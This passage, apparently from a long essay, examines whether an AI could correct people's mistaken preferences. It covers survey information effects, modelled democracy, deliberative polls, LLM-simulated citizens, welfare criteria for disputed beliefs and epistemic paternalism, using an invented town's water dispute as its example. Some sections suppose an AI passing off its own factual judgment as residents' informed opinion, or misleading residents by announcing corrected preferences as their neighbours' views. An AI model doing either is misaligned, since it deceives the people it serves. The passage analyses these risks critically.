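4. They average the new predictions and compare the result with the opinions people actually gave. The difference is the information effect.

The model is usually a logistic regression, which in its simplest form is:

log odds of support = a + b × quiz score + a term for each personal characteristic

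Suppose each extra right answer multiplies the odds of support by 1.2. A man who got two questions out of four right has a 40% chance of supporting the policy, so his odds are 0.67. If he had got all four right, his odds would be 0.67 × 1.2², or 0.96, which is a 49% chance. The calculation therefore counts him as 0.49 of a supporter instead of 0.40, rather than turning him from an opponent into a supporter.

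It also doesn't give everyone the opinions of the people who did best on the quiz. In this invented town, opinions about a water filter vary with housing as well as with knowledge:

| | Low quiz score | High quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 10% of the town, of whom 50% want the filter | 40% of the town, of whom 40% want it |
| Renters | 40% of the town, of whom 70% want it | 10% of the town, of whom 60% want it |

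Overall, 55% of the town wants the filter. Among high scorers the figure is 44%, but most of them own their homes. The calculation assigns each low scorer the level of support found among high scorers with the same kind of housing. That puts half the town at 40% and half at 60%, so informed support is 50%.

In *The case for modelled democracy*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2022) applied the method to Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU. He used a 2017 survey of 2,194 people, 1,467 of whom had answered all the questions he needed. When he set everyone's knowledge to the maximum, support for remaining in the EU rose from 49.4% to 54.5%. In the referendum, 48.1% voted to remain.

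Individuals' errors can be large even when their effect on the total is modest. In *The Irrational Electorate*, published in The Wilson Quarterly, Larry Bartels reports that voters' choices in the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 fell about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips. Yet many of the errors cancelled out, and the same candidates would have won all six elections if voters had been fully informed. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) found that surveys of policy opinion often misrepresent the mix of voices in a society, partly because some groups know more about politics than others. In a later book, he put the average effect at 12.8 percentage points for individuals and 6.5 for the public as a whole.

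### Do informed people differ only in what they know?

*Why information matters in politics*, a guide to the method, explains that the result of the calculation is a causal claim. The calculation estimates what low scorers would have thought with more knowledge by using high scorers with the same recorded characteristics as stand-ins. This works only if knowledge is the only relevant difference between the two groups. Researchers could inform people at random in an experiment, but people in a survey have informed themselves, and those who did so may be unusual in other ways.

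Suppose that people who trust officials follow the news more closely and are also less afraid of their tap water. If the survey doesn't measure trust, the model's estimate of the effect of knowledge will include the effect of trust, and the model will predict that information would calm everyone. In Happyville, this prediction would be wrong, because the Director has already given the residents the information and they don't believe him.

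The guide recommends weighting respondents so that the informed and uninformed groups have a similar mix of ages, incomes and so on. But researchers can only balance characteristics they have measured.

Controlling for everything doesn't work either, because holding a person's attitudes fixed rules out in advance that information could change them. But if the model holds nothing fixed, it gives everyone the same average shift, and we learn little about any particular person. Ahlstrom-Vij's main model includes party and union membership. Without them, informed support for Remain is 55.7%, and with an added measure of authoritarian attitudes it is 51.9%. He would normally leave that measure out, because information may affect how people express such attitudes. He suggests averaging the results of several reasonable models. All three of his results are above half, but a random sample of 1,467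 people has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so 51.9% is not a secure majority.

To choose what to hold fixed, the statistician has to decide which parts of a person are values and which are opinions that facts might change. A voter's loyalty to a party could be either. The shopkeeper watching Ben take the anchovies faces the same problem, but the statistician has to settle it for a whole electorate at once.

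### Who writes the quiz?

Researchers can usually agree on the quiz because its answers are matters of public record. But the quiz doesn't directly test the belief in dispute. In one of the guide's examples, Lucy wants harsh sentences because she believes they reduce crime. A quiz about parties and office-holders would not show whether she is wrong.

Ahlstrom-Vij replies that people who know a lot about one area of politics tend to know a lot about others, and that quizzes with different questions give similar results. This is a good reason not to worry much about which office-holders a quiz includes, but a weaker reason to think that high scorers are right about sentencing. Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, found that specific facts, such as whether the crime rate is rising or falling, influence people's political views in ways that measures of general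 knowledge don't adequately capture. Not knowing these facts had the most effect on Americans with the most general political knowledge. So someone can get full marks on a general knowledge quiz and still want a policy because of a false belief about crime.

Even a perfect score may not show that someone is well informed. In the guide's worked example, on immigration, 46% of the 34,366 British respondents answered all four questions correctly. The guide warns readers to consider how easy the questions were when interpreting the result.

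The researchers never have to say who is right about the disputed fact. In effect, the factual standard is whatever high scorers with a similar background believe, so the calculation can't remove an error they share. In Happyville, every resident is willing to pay for clean water, including any who would score highly on a quiz, so the calculation would put informed support for the clean-up at 100%.

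High scorers also have to get their beliefs from someone. The political scientist John Zaller found that well-informed people are the best at picking out messages from political elites who share their outlook and rejecting the rest. Ahlstrom-Vij considers this a sensible division of labour, since few people have time to work out a position on everything. It probably helps people find policies that fit their values. But if a party's leaders are wrong about a fact, its best-informed supporters may be the most likely to believe them, and the calculation would then include that mistake in its estimate of what other people would want.

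### Modelled democracy

Ahlstrom-Vij proposes using these calculations to decide elections. Instead of casting a ballot, each voter would give a long interview about their political preferences and take the quiz, and the modelled preferences would determine the winner. He calls this modelled democracy and proposes investigating it, not adopting it now. He wants to reduce the harm done by public ignorance without taking the vote away from anyone, because giving power only to the educated would fail Estlund's test of acceptability to all qualified points of view.

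Ahlstrom-Vij's main argument is about regret. A voter supports cutting immigration only because she thinks it will help the economy. She later learns that it won't. If someone asks whether she really wanted the cuts, she will say no. She will also be more troubled by her own past support for them than by a stranger's. He thinks the best explanation is that she acted against what she really preferred. If so, she had the informed preference all along, and a government that acts on it is doing what she really wants.

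A simpler explanation of the regret is that people feel responsible for their own mistakes and not for a stranger's. But even if Ahlstrom-Vij is right about this voter, she has learned a particular fact and accepted it. Under modelled democracy, the voters may have learned nothing, and the model doesn't identify any false belief. If the model moves a Leave voter towards Remain, nobody could tell her what she got wrong. She may have got nothing wrong, because the shift reflects an average difference between people who resemble her.

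Estlund's worry that educated people share hidden biases also counts against models that use education as a measure of knowledge. Ahlstrom-Vij answers that his method tests knowledge directly, and that anyone who names a missing factor can add it to the model. He argues that if the mere possibility of an unknown bias were enough to reject a system, no electoral system would be legitimate, because low turnout and badly drawn districts also distort results. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty, but a party that lost an election decided by a model would have to dispute the choice of variables rather than ask for a recount, as it could after an ordinary election. In his own example, that choice moved the Remain vote by almost four points.

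There is also the question of who has authorised the computed opinion. Ahlstrom-Vij cites research showing that people accept decisions that go against them if they feel someone has listened, and he expects the interviews to have this effect. But some voters might feel ignored if they learned that the model had discounted their answers because of their quiz results. As with the panel of toxicologists, a country could authorise the system by an ordinary vote, but a developer could not authorise it alone.

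### How a deliberative poll works

In a newspaper poll in January 2003, two months before the United States invaded Iraq, 44% of American respondents said that some or most of the September 11 hijackers were Iraqi. None were, and only a sixth of respondents knew that. *Informed Public Opinion About Foreign Policy* (Brady, Fishkin and Luskin, 2003) opens its case for deliberative polling with these figures.

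The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the late 1980s. *Considered Opinions* describes the poll's purpose as showing what the public would think if it considered the issues more earnestly and had more information. The organisers survey a random sample, give the participants balanced briefing materials, and bring them together, typically for a weekend. Participants discuss the issue in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree with each other. They aren't asked to reach a consensus. At the end, they answer the original survey again in private.

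In 2017, the South Korean government used such a poll to decide whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The committee in charge reported these results for the 471 people who completed it:

| | Resume construction | Halt it | Undecided | Share for resuming among those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% | 57% |
| After study materials and presentations | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 59% |
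| After the three-day session | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% | 59% |

The government accepted the result and resumed construction. The main change was that almost all the undecided participants reached a view. The balance between the two sides hardly moved, although these totals can't show how many people switched sides.

In other polls, people with firm views have moved a long way. During America in One Room, a 2019 poll of 526 registered voters, the share of Republicans who wanted to require undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live and work legally in the US fell from 79% to 40%. It is difficult to know how much of this change came from the facts in the briefing and how much from spending a weekend with people they would never normally meet. The weekend may have changed what they care about as well as what they believe.

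### When one side rejects the facts

The organisers usually appoint an advisory board to decide what goes into the briefing. The board includes people from opposing sides, who review drafts until they can accept the text as accurate and balanced. If a nuclear company and an environmental group both accept a sentence about reactor safety, it probably doesn't favour either of them. The board's agreement serves as the factual standard for the participants. This resembles the Community Notes rule, except that board members can negotiate the wording.

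Suppose Happyville held a deliberative poll, and its board included a residents' group that rejected the ten assessors' finding. If every member had to approve the briefing, the board could not give the experts' 1% as the chance of illness. It could print 1% and the residents' 20% side by side, with the reasons for each. That would describe the dispute honestly, but it might make a rumour look as well supported as the work of ten laboratories. If the organisers overruled the group, they would be choosing the expert standard themselves. The group might walk out and tell the town that the officials had rigged the poll, and many residents would believe it.

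Printing both figures could still help, because participants would be able to question the assessors as well as the Director, whom they distrust. They could ask who paid for the tests and why even the assessors from the activist group found nothing.

### Accuracy, consent and scale

Unlike the statistical method, a deliberative poll can address the particular belief a preference depends on. Participants in Happyville would learn about the water rather than who the Speaker of the House is. Ahlstrom-Vij, following Althaus, objects that a few days of briefing can't replace the background knowledge and habits of thought that well-informed people build up over years, which affect how they interpret anything new. He has a point, but a resident may not need years of political education to understand ten negative tests. Neither method checks whether the resulting opinions are true.

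The people in a deliberative poll know what the organisers want them to consider and can reject it, so for them this is correction in conversation. But if 100 of Happyville's 1,000 adults took part and most of them turned against the filter, the other 900 would still put the risk at 20%. A Director who then counted the whole town as opposing the filter would be correcting those 900 people's preferences in the count, as modelled democracy does. He could at least send them to neighbours who had changed their minds and could explain why.

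The statistical method is easier to repeat, since researchers can run the calculation for every question in an existing survey. But it needs many respondents. By one rule of thumb, a model needs at least ten for each quantity it estimates, so Ahlstrom-Vij's referendum model, which estimates 67, needs at least 670. He would not use a model like this for fewer than 1,000 voters, so Happyville would only just qualify. A deliberative poll takes up several days of hundreds of people's time and covers only a few issues, so an AI that has to judge thousands of preferences a day can't rely on a poll for each of them.

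### Simulated citizens

In theory, a language model could simulate the participants. It would take on the characteristics of each person in a sample, read the briefing, debate other simulated citizens and report a final opinion within minutes.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested this idea against the Korean poll. The researchers built AI agents from the records of survey respondents, chosen to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. The agents read summaries of the issue, then debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six. They reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor its later changes. Debate didn't consistently help, since agents that only talked to themselves were sometimes as close to the real panel as the agents that debated.

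The failure on starting opinions is especially discouraging because the researchers had selected the records partly by opinion. The panel's real results had also been public since 2017, so the model may well have been trained on them.

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) gives five models a similar test, with America in One Room as the human benchmark. In its largest run, GPT-5.1 plays 526 personas who each answer 72 questions on a scale from 0 to 10. The model answers before and after the briefing without seeing its earlier answers, because the human participants didn't see theirs. All five models were trained to follow instructions, but that may not explain why they mimic the public poorly, since the paper cites recent work suggesting that models without this training fail in similar ways. GPT-5.1 is no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may do better.

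Even if a simulation matched past polls, it would still be unclear where its facts came from. If a simulated resident of Happyville reads the assessors' report and stops worrying, a real resident might have done the same, or the language model might have judged the water safe itself. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because Nguyen and Salim found that models confuse what a person believes with what is true. If that is what happened, the AI would be presenting its own judgment of the facts as the residents' informed opinion. One way to check is to put a plausible error in the briefing that most residents would not notice. If the simulated residents kept rejecting it, they would be relying on the model's information about water rather than on what real residents would have believed.

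## Can preferences be corrected without deciding who is right?

Deliberative polls, statistical models and simulated citizens all need somebody to supply the facts. Economists face the same problem when they ask what a planner, an imagined official who wants everyone to do as well as possible, should do about people with mistaken beliefs. They usually assume the planner knows the true probabilities. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, object that a real planner often finds it as hard as everyone else to tell which beliefs are right. They ask, "which belief should the planner use?", and propose a test that sometimes works without answering that question. If such a test worked in general, an AI could correct preferences without anybody supplying the facts.

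### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The Pareto principle, which economists normally accept, holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, the planner should too. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a counterexample in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel, although either could back down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each values winning at 10, dying at −50 and calling off the duel at 0, and is 90% sure that he will win. Each then expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 from fighting, so both want to fight. But fighting is only worthwhile with a chance of winning above 5 in 6, and they can't both have that. If they shared the same estimate of who would win, at least one of them would back out.

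Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this spurious unanimity. He argues that when people want the same thing for different reasons, their agreement gives a planner no reason to act on it. The planner also has to know their reasons, here the probabilities they assign and how much they value each outcome. Mongin doesn't assume anyone is irrational, since thoughtful people can reach different probabilities. An AI that recorded only stated preferences would list the duel as something everybody wants.

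Happyville's unanimity isn't spurious in this sense, because the residents all want the filter for the same reason. If that reason is mistaken, they all share the mistake.

Gilboa and his co-authors propose applying the Pareto principle only to choices on which people hold identical beliefs. They show that society's probability is then a weighted average of individuals' probabilities. In Happyville every resident says 20%, so any weighted average is also 20%, and the filter is installed. The ten assessors affect the result only if somebody decides to include their estimates in the average.

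Even identical beliefs can mislead a planner. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that people may agree on a choice they would all reject if they pooled what they know. In an invented example, a contaminant is equally likely to be substance A, B or C, and a filter removes A and B but not C. One neighbour has evidence that rules out A, and another has evidence that rules out B. Each thinks the filter has a 50% chance of working, and both want it. If they shared their evidence, they would realise that the contaminant is C and the filter is useless.

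An AI that talked to both neighbours could correct them using only their own evidence. It would still have to trust that evidence, but it wouldn't need to take sides, because the neighbours' findings don't conflict. Happyville's residents have no findings to pool, because none of them has tested the water.

### The pillow bet

Brunnermeier and his co-authors begin with a story about two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who argued about a pillow. Joe was 90% sure that it had a natural filling, and Bob was 90% sure that it didn't. They agreed that whoever was wrong would pay the other $100. They could find out only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would pay $50 to replace it. Each of them expected to gain

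0.9 × ($100 − $50) − 0.1 × $100 = $35

Together they expected to make $70 from a bet that was certain to cost them $50. The $100 would only move from one to the other, and they would lose the pillow whoever won.

The belief-neutral criterion generalises this reasoning. The planner considers every mixture of the parties' beliefs, which for two people means

mixed belief = h × Joe's belief + (1 − h) × Bob's belief, with h anywhere from 0 to 1

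She then works out everyone's total expected welfare under each mixture. If a choice does worse than the alternative under all of them, she can reject it without saying who is wrong. For the pillow, the chance of a natural filling ranges from 10% to 90% across the mixtures, and the total is −$50 under every one.

Adding up dollars assumes that a dollar is worth the same to both men. A second version of the criterion avoids this assumption. By Joe's belief, the bet transfers an expected $80 from Bob to Joe and destroys a pillow, so both would do better if Bob gave Joe $80 instead. By Bob's belief, both would do better if Joe paid Bob. By any weighted average of their beliefs, both would do better with some direct payment, or none, than with the bet.

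An AI assistant working for both men could therefore decline to arrange the bet without knowing anything about pillows, but it would need to know why they were betting. If they enjoyed the argument enough to pay $50 for it, nothing would be wrong with the bet. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest that the planner ask them.

The criterion works less well when the cost of a choice depends on who is right. In another version of the story, Bob is 90% sure that the pillow is poisonous, and removing a poisonous pillow is worth $100 to society. Under Joe's belief, cutting the pillow open has an expected value of 0.9 × (−$50) + 0.1 × $100 = −$35. Under Bob's belief, the expected value is 0.1 × (−$50) + 0.9 × $100 = $85. The expected value is negative under some mixtures of their beliefs and positive under others, so the criterion gives no verdict on the bet.

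### Why the criterion fails in Happyville

Happyville's water resembles the poisonous pillow. If the residents' estimate of 20% has weight w and the experts' 1% has the rest, the mixed estimate is 1% + 19% × w, which exceeds the 10% threshold when w is above about 47%. The filter is therefore justified under some mixtures but not others, so there is no verdict. Adding the AI's estimate of 12% makes no difference, because it lies between the other two.

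The planner could reach a verdict by excluding some people's estimates. Without the experts, the estimates run from 12% to 20% and the filter passes, but with only the experts, it fails. Brunnermeier and colleagues allow the planner to exclude a belief she knows is wrong, or to add one that is likely to be right. In Happyville, deciding which beliefs to exclude would mean choosing the factual standard.

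When the criterion gives no verdict, they advise the planner not to intervene in the market. That advice is unclear here. If the Director is deciding whether to buy a filter, not intervening presumably means not buying it. If the town already has one and he is thinking of removing it, not intervening means leaving it in place. For an AI whose job is to carry out residents' requests, it might mean ordering the filter. Whether the town ends up with a filter then depends on what counts as doing nothing, even though the water is the same in each case.

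A more basic reason why the criterion doesn't suit Happyville is that the residents are betting against nature. Joe and Bob had conflicting beliefs and bet against each other, so one man's winnings were the other's loss. In slides with the same title as the paper, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2012) say that the criterion doesn't apply to an individual's irrational behaviour against nature, because nature's welfare doesn't count. They designed it to find losses caused by disagreement, so it can miss a mistake that everyone shares. Someone who smokes because he underestimates the danger is also betting against nature, as are most of the people whose preferences an AI might correct.

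They describe one useful exception. Suppose every motorist knows the average accident rate but thinks accidents happen to other people. The motorists can't all be safer than average, so a planner can support a seat-belt law without knowing which of them are mistaken. Similarly, suppose Happyville's households accepted that 1% of them would fall ill, but each feared that its own risk was 20%. The filter would then prevent an average loss of 10 per household at a cost of 100, and the Director could reject it without saying which households were worrying too much. But Happyville's residents don't accept the 1% figure for the town, so he can't use this argument.

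The criterion is more useful in Portney's lawsuit over a polluting factory. Suppose the residents and the factory's owner are each 90% sure of winning a $1,000,000 case, and a trial would cost them $100,000 in total. As with the pillow, the million would only move from one side to the other, while the legal costs would be lost whoever won, so they should settle. But the residents' belief implies a settlement of around $900,000, and the owner's around $100,000. An AI could therefore recommend settling without deciding who is right, but it couldn't recommend an amount that way.

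### A planner who distrusts every estimate

Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, considers a planner who suspects that all the available beliefs are somewhat wrong. She judges each policy by imagining an adversary who chooses the probabilities that do the most harm, but who pays a penalty for straying from the beliefs she finds plausible:

value of a policy = the minimum, over all probabilities p, of [expected welfare under p + λ × distance from p to the nearest plausible belief]

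The number λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. When λ is low, the adversary can stray further, so the planner is more cautious.

Suppose she finds only the experts' 1% plausible. With Mudekereza's measure of distance, which statisticians call relative entropy, going without a filter costs a household

λ × ln(1 − 0.01 + 0.01 × e^(1000/λ))

If she fully trusts the 1%, the cost is the expected loss of 10. At λ = 500 it rises to 31, and at λ = 250 it reaches 107, more than the 100 she would pay for a filter. So a planner who starts from the experts' figure can still buy the filter if she distrusts that figure enough. Choosing λ means deciding how far to trust the assessors, which is what the Director and the residents originally disagreed about.

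Mudekereza proves that, under his assumptions, a cautious planner facing people with different beliefs adopts one individual's belief rather than a compromise. That person becomes what Mongin has called a "probability dictator". The result depends on assuming that the planner sees less information in a mixture of beliefs than in the beliefs that make it up. In Happyville, the assessors have reasons for 1% and the residents have reasons for 20%, but nobody has reasons for the average, 10.5%. Making the planner consider every mixture, as in the belief-neutral criterion, doesn't help, because the mixtures never change how she values a policy.

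It matters a great deal whose belief she adopts. In Mudekereza's model, she picks the one under which the best policy produces the most welfare. If λ is 500 and her only options are the filter or nothing, she picks the experts' figure of 1%. Under that belief, the loss from going without a filter is only 31, while under 12% or 20% the best she can do is pay 100 for the filter. If the residents had said 1% and the experts 20%, she would have sided with the residents. The rule favours the most reassuring belief, so it isn't a good way to find out whether water is safe.

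Mudekereza finds that a compromise is possible if people's tastes differ enough and they share some beliefs. Each person must hold a range of plausible estimates rather than a single figure. If the residents would consider anything from 5% to 25%, and the experts anything from 0.1% to 6%, the planner can work with the overlap of 5% to 6%, which is too low to justify the filter. The method is promising because it uses whatever agreement exists, but it depends on people being willing to admit that they might be wrong. A resident who refuses to consider anything but 20% would leave no overlap.

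### Averaging the three standards

A simpler compromise is to average the estimates from the residents, the AI and the experts. With equal weights, the average is (20 + 12 + 1) / 3 = 11%, and Happyville gets its filter. With half the weight on the experts and a quarter each on the residents and the AI, the average is 8.5%, and Happyville doesn't get the filter.

| How the estimates are combined | Chance of illness | Net gain per household | Install the filter? |
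|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 11% | +10 | Yes |
| Half on the experts, a quarter each on the residents and the AI | 8.5% | −15 | No |
| One share each for 1,000 residents, ten assessors and the AI | 19.8% | +98 | Yes |
| Equal weights, averaging the odds by multiplication | 6.6% | −34 | No |

The last row averages the three odds by multiplying them and taking the cube root. The advantage of this method is that if everyone learns the same new fact, they get the same result whether they update their estimates before or after averaging them. With an ordinary average, the order can change the answer. So people who agree on equal weights could still disagree about the filter.

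Averaging reduces the effect of any one source's mistakes. If the AI's estimate is three points too high, it raises an equal-weight average of three estimates by only one point. Averaging also gives every party some influence, which may make the result easier to accept.

But people can still disagree about the weights. If the residents and the AI have equal weight, the filter fails whenever the experts have more than 40%. Anyone who wants to give the experts half the weight has to explain why they are more reliable about this water, and that is also the argument for adopting their estimate outright. An AI that has read the experts' reports is partly repeating them, so giving it a third of the weight may count the experts twice. One could set the weights by each source's past accuracy, but nobody in Happyville has a record of predicting illness from this substance.

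### Asking people what they would want if they were wrong

An AI could also ask residents to assume a figure, as in the choice between radon and the waste site: "If the chance of illness were 1%, would you still want the filter?" Most would probably say no, but a few might dread the illness enough to say yes. By asking about several probabilities, the AI could learn each household's threshold without having to tell anyone they were mistaken.

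Sometimes the AI only needs to ask a household what it would want under each estimate of the chance of illness. If the household wants the filter at 1%, 12% and 20%, the AI can record that preference without choosing between the estimates. The same is true if the household wouldn't want the filter even at 20%. Other households' answers amount to a rule, such as "buy the filter if the chance of illness is above 10%". To follow that rule, the AI has to decide what the chance is, and for that it needs a factual standard.

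The wording of the question matters as well. A resident who agrees that she wouldn't want the filter "if the water proved to be safe" probably means if it proved safe to her own satisfaction. The Director could point to the ten assessors and say that her condition has been met, but she never agreed to let him or them judge that. The AI should ask what evidence would convince her and who would have to produce it.

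She might answer that the residents could choose the standard themselves. They could pick a laboratory, agree on a test, and say in advance what result would change their minds. That commitment would make it harder for either side to reject the test just because it disliked the result. In Happyville they might still refuse, since ten assessors have already found nothing and the residents can guess what an eleventh would find.

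### Letting the public set the aims

Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, propose dividing the work between the public and experts. They imagine Alice, a member of the public rating a chatbot's replies to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, so she prefers the replies she thinks will help. Since she has no medical training, she may prefer replies that won't. Her rating reflects both what she wants and what she predicts, and if she chooses wrongly, only the prediction is mistaken.

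Their remedy is to ask the public about aims and leave the predictions to someone else. In simplified form, they score an action by taking each aim j and multiplying two numbers:

support for an action = sum over all aims j of [how much the public wants j × how much the action changes the chance of j]

In an ordinary vote, each person supplies both numbers, but in this scheme the public supplies only the first. The second comes from the "best available world model", which for now means human experts.

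Konya and colleagues tried this on chatbot conversations about mental health, in three categories ranging from requests for information to emergencies. About 300 Americans discussed what outcomes a chatbot should aim for or avoid, and GPT-4 turned the widely shared ideas into a draft. Seven mental health experts revised it, and about 300 more members of the public voted on the result. Each set of aims had the support of 96% to 98% of voters, and of at least 92% in every demographic group measured. An earlier process, in which the public judged a whole policy for the chatbot, had reached only 76% support. The researchers suspect that support rose because people no longer had to agree on what would work.

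The experts then wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each category, and judged whether each rule would help or hinder each aim. A language model scored 65 chatbot replies by how well they followed the rules. Its scores closely matched the experts' own ratings, with a correlation of 0.84. This is good evidence that a model can apply experts' rules much as the experts would, but it doesn't show that the rules help people in distress, because the comparison didn't include what happened to users.

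The experts may also have mixed up what they wanted with what they predicted. The rules they personally supported more strongly at first were, if anything, slightly less useful for scoring replies. Their judgments of how a rule would affect each aim predicted its usefulness a little better. These correlations are weak and come from a small sample, but they suggest that asking experts narrow questions helps.

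Some of the public's aims already contained a factual standard. For example, one aim was to avoid an outcome in which the user "develops a clinically inaccurate perception of mental health". Anyone who voted for this aim left clinicians to decide what is accurate. One of the rules for reaching the public's aims also required the chatbot to check users' statements before accepting them.

In Happyville, the scheme amounts to using the experts' figure. The residents would vote overwhelmingly for good health at a reasonable price, the experts would advise that a filter does almost nothing for health, and the Director wouldn't buy one. The residents would object just as they do now, because they never disagreed with him about aims. Separating aims from predictions is more useful when people don't yet know which of the two they disagree about.

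Konya and colleagues also suggest that more capable models could eventually replace the experts, while the public keeps control of the aims. In their test, GPT-4 predicted the effects of rules about as well as a single expert, but not as well as several experts combined. This test, too, measured agreement with experts rather than the rules' real effects.

### Requiring only that the AI not make errors worse

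A more modest approach is to stop the AI from adding to people's mistakes. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, treat preferences as things that change through contact with AI, and propose limits on how an AI may change them. One limit concerns factual errors that feed into preferences. They mention their own earlier research, in which correcting students' mistaken theories about education changed what the students wanted from it. The rule is that for every belief b that influences a preference,

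expected error of b after the AI acts ≤ error of b before it acts

The AI may also reduce errors where there is reliable evidence, but it doesn't have to. The rule covers only factual errors, not moral disagreement, and Kanwal and Tran recommend caution where evidence is scarce.

They measure error against "an appropriate evidential standard" but don't specify what that standard is. Suppose error means the distance between a resident's estimate and the one the standard supports, and she starts at 20%. Whether the AI may have a given conversation with her then depends on which standard is chosen.

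| Her estimate after the conversation | Experts' standard (1%) | AI's standard (12%) | Residents' standard (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Error rises from 19 to 24 points: forbidden | Rises from 8 to 13: forbidden | Rises from 0 to 5: forbidden |
| 15% | Falls from 19 to 14: allowed | Falls from 8 to 3: allowed | Rises from 0 to 5: forbidden |
| 3% | Falls from 19 to 2: allowed | Rises from 8 to 9: forbidden | Rises from 0 to 17: forbidden |

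The top row shows that the rule limits what the AI may do even before anyone chooses a standard. All three standards forbid the AI from frightening her further, so it could follow that part of the rule while the town argued about the rest. This resembles the belief-neutral criterion, except that it judges a change in someone's belief rather than a purchase. But the AI would have to reject the residents' standard to reassure her at all, and its own as well to reassure her fully.

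Taken literally, the rule also covers changes the AI didn't cause, because it compares only her error before and after. If a rumour is about to push her estimate to 25%, an AI that says nothing breaks the rule. The rule could also stop the AI from telling people the truth. A newcomer might rightly put the risk at 1%, but jump to 5% on hearing that the water contains an unfamiliar substance. Telling him about the substance would be truthful but would increase his error. A better rule might compare people's beliefs with what they would have been without the AI, and judge them after they have had time to ask questions.

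The rule restricts only what the AI does to people's beliefs, so the AI could still correct their preferences when it counts them. It could leave every resident's estimate at 20%, record all of them as not wanting a filter, and still fully comply with the rule.

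## When may people be corrected without their consent?

Kanwal and Tran's rule would stop an AI from making people's beliefs less accurate, but it leaves open when the AI must ask them first. An AI could choose what a resident of Happyville reads about the water, or record her as not wanting a filter, without consulting her. Philosophers have argued since the early 1990s about when it is acceptable to manage what people learn in order to improve their beliefs.

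### The judge and the jury

American judges sometimes keep a defendant's past crimes from the jury. The information may be relevant, but jurors are likely to make too much of it, so they may reach a more accurate verdict without it. Alvin Goldman used this practice in 1991 to introduce the idea of epistemic paternalism. He compares the practice to parents keeping dangerous toys away from their children, in a passage quoted in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value* (Pritchard, 2013). He was arguing against the principle that people should always get all the relevant evidence if it can be provided with almost no effort or expense.

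Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who later proposed modelled democracy, gave the standard definition in 2013. An act is epistemically paternalistic if it meets three conditions:

- **Interference:** it limits someone's freedom to inquire in whatever way they see fit.
- **No consultation:** the person interfering doesn't ask them whether to do so.
- **Improvement:** at least part of the purpose is to make them epistemically better off, for example by giving them more true beliefs.

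The last condition concerns only the purpose, so a judge who withholds the defendant's record has acted paternalistically even if the jury then gets the verdict wrong.

Juries are an unusual case, however, because the main beneficiary is the defendant, not the jurors, as Pritchard notes, and because jurors know they are taking on a role with special rules. Bernal and Axtell (2020), in their introduction to *Epistemic Paternalism*, compare jurors to scientists in a blinded experiment, who accept that not knowing certain things will protect them from their own biases. A resident who asks an AI about her water has not agreed to any such rules.

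In *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, Jackson argues that the definition of epistemic paternalism should require a lack of consent rather than a lack of consultation. Suppose the AI asks a resident whether it may filter her news about the water, she says no, and it does so anyway. A definition that requires a lack of consultation wouldn't count this as paternalism, yet it seems more paternalistic than filtering her news without asking.

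Jackson also argues that withholding evidence is only one way to interfere. A doctor can tell a patient something she asked not to know, and a teacher can make students favour one theory by stressing its simplicity and never mentioning how little it explains. The order in which people receive information can also affect their conclusions. To exclude cases like a talkative neighbour who tells everyone about his job, Jackson suggests that the interference has to be intentional and significant, but she admits that it is unclear what counts as significant. That uncertainty matters for an AI because every answer it gives puts some facts first and leaves others out.

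### Which corrections fit the definition?

Correcting preferences in the count mostly falls outside the definition. If the AI records a resident as not wanting a filter, she can still read, ask and believe what she likes. The AI overrides her preference to benefit her, without trying to improve her beliefs. That is closer to ordinary paternalism, such as a law that makes drivers wear seat belts. If the Director's reason for refusing the filter is to save other people's money, the correction may not be paternalism at all.

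Correcting someone in conversation can be plain argument or epistemic paternalism, depending on how the AI does it. The table applies Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions to some things an AI might do in Happyville.

| What the AI does | Interferes with her inquiry? | Without asking her? | To improve her beliefs? | Epistemic paternalism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records her as not wanting a filter | No | Yes | No | No |
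| Answers her question about the assessors' tests | No | No | Yes | No |
| Describes the tests when she asked only for the price of a filter | Slightly | Yes | Yes | Borderline |
| Hides a discredited study that would alarm her | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hides the same study to protect the water company | Yes | Yes | No | No, but worse |

Correcting people's preferences in the count can still affect their inquiry indirectly. If the Director announces that most of the town doesn't want a filter, and the figure comes from corrected preferences, residents will think their neighbours have stopped worrying. Some may take this as evidence that the water is safe. The AI would then have changed their beliefs by misleading them about what other people think.

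### Can giving reasons be an intrusion?

In 2014, the philosopher George Tsai described a father who wants his daughter to go to law school instead of studying philosophy. He gives her reasons to study law, without lying to her or threatening her, and keeps giving them until they overwhelm her, because he doesn't trust her to decide well by herself. Tsai thinks this can be paternalistic even if every reason is a good one, because the father intrudes on a decision that she should have room to think through.

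An AI could do this more easily than any father, because it never gets tired and always has a reply. But it may not need to, since shorter replies still worked in Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy beliefs. It could make its case briefly and leave the resident to think.

Unrequested reasons can be appropriate, even between the father and daughter in Tsai's example. If she were about to miss a deadline she had forgotten, he should tell her. Similarly, one sentence from an AI about the ten assessors gives a resident something to consider before she spends 100 on a filter. But if the AI brings the subject up again every time she asks about something else, it is intruding as the father did.

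### When is interference justified?

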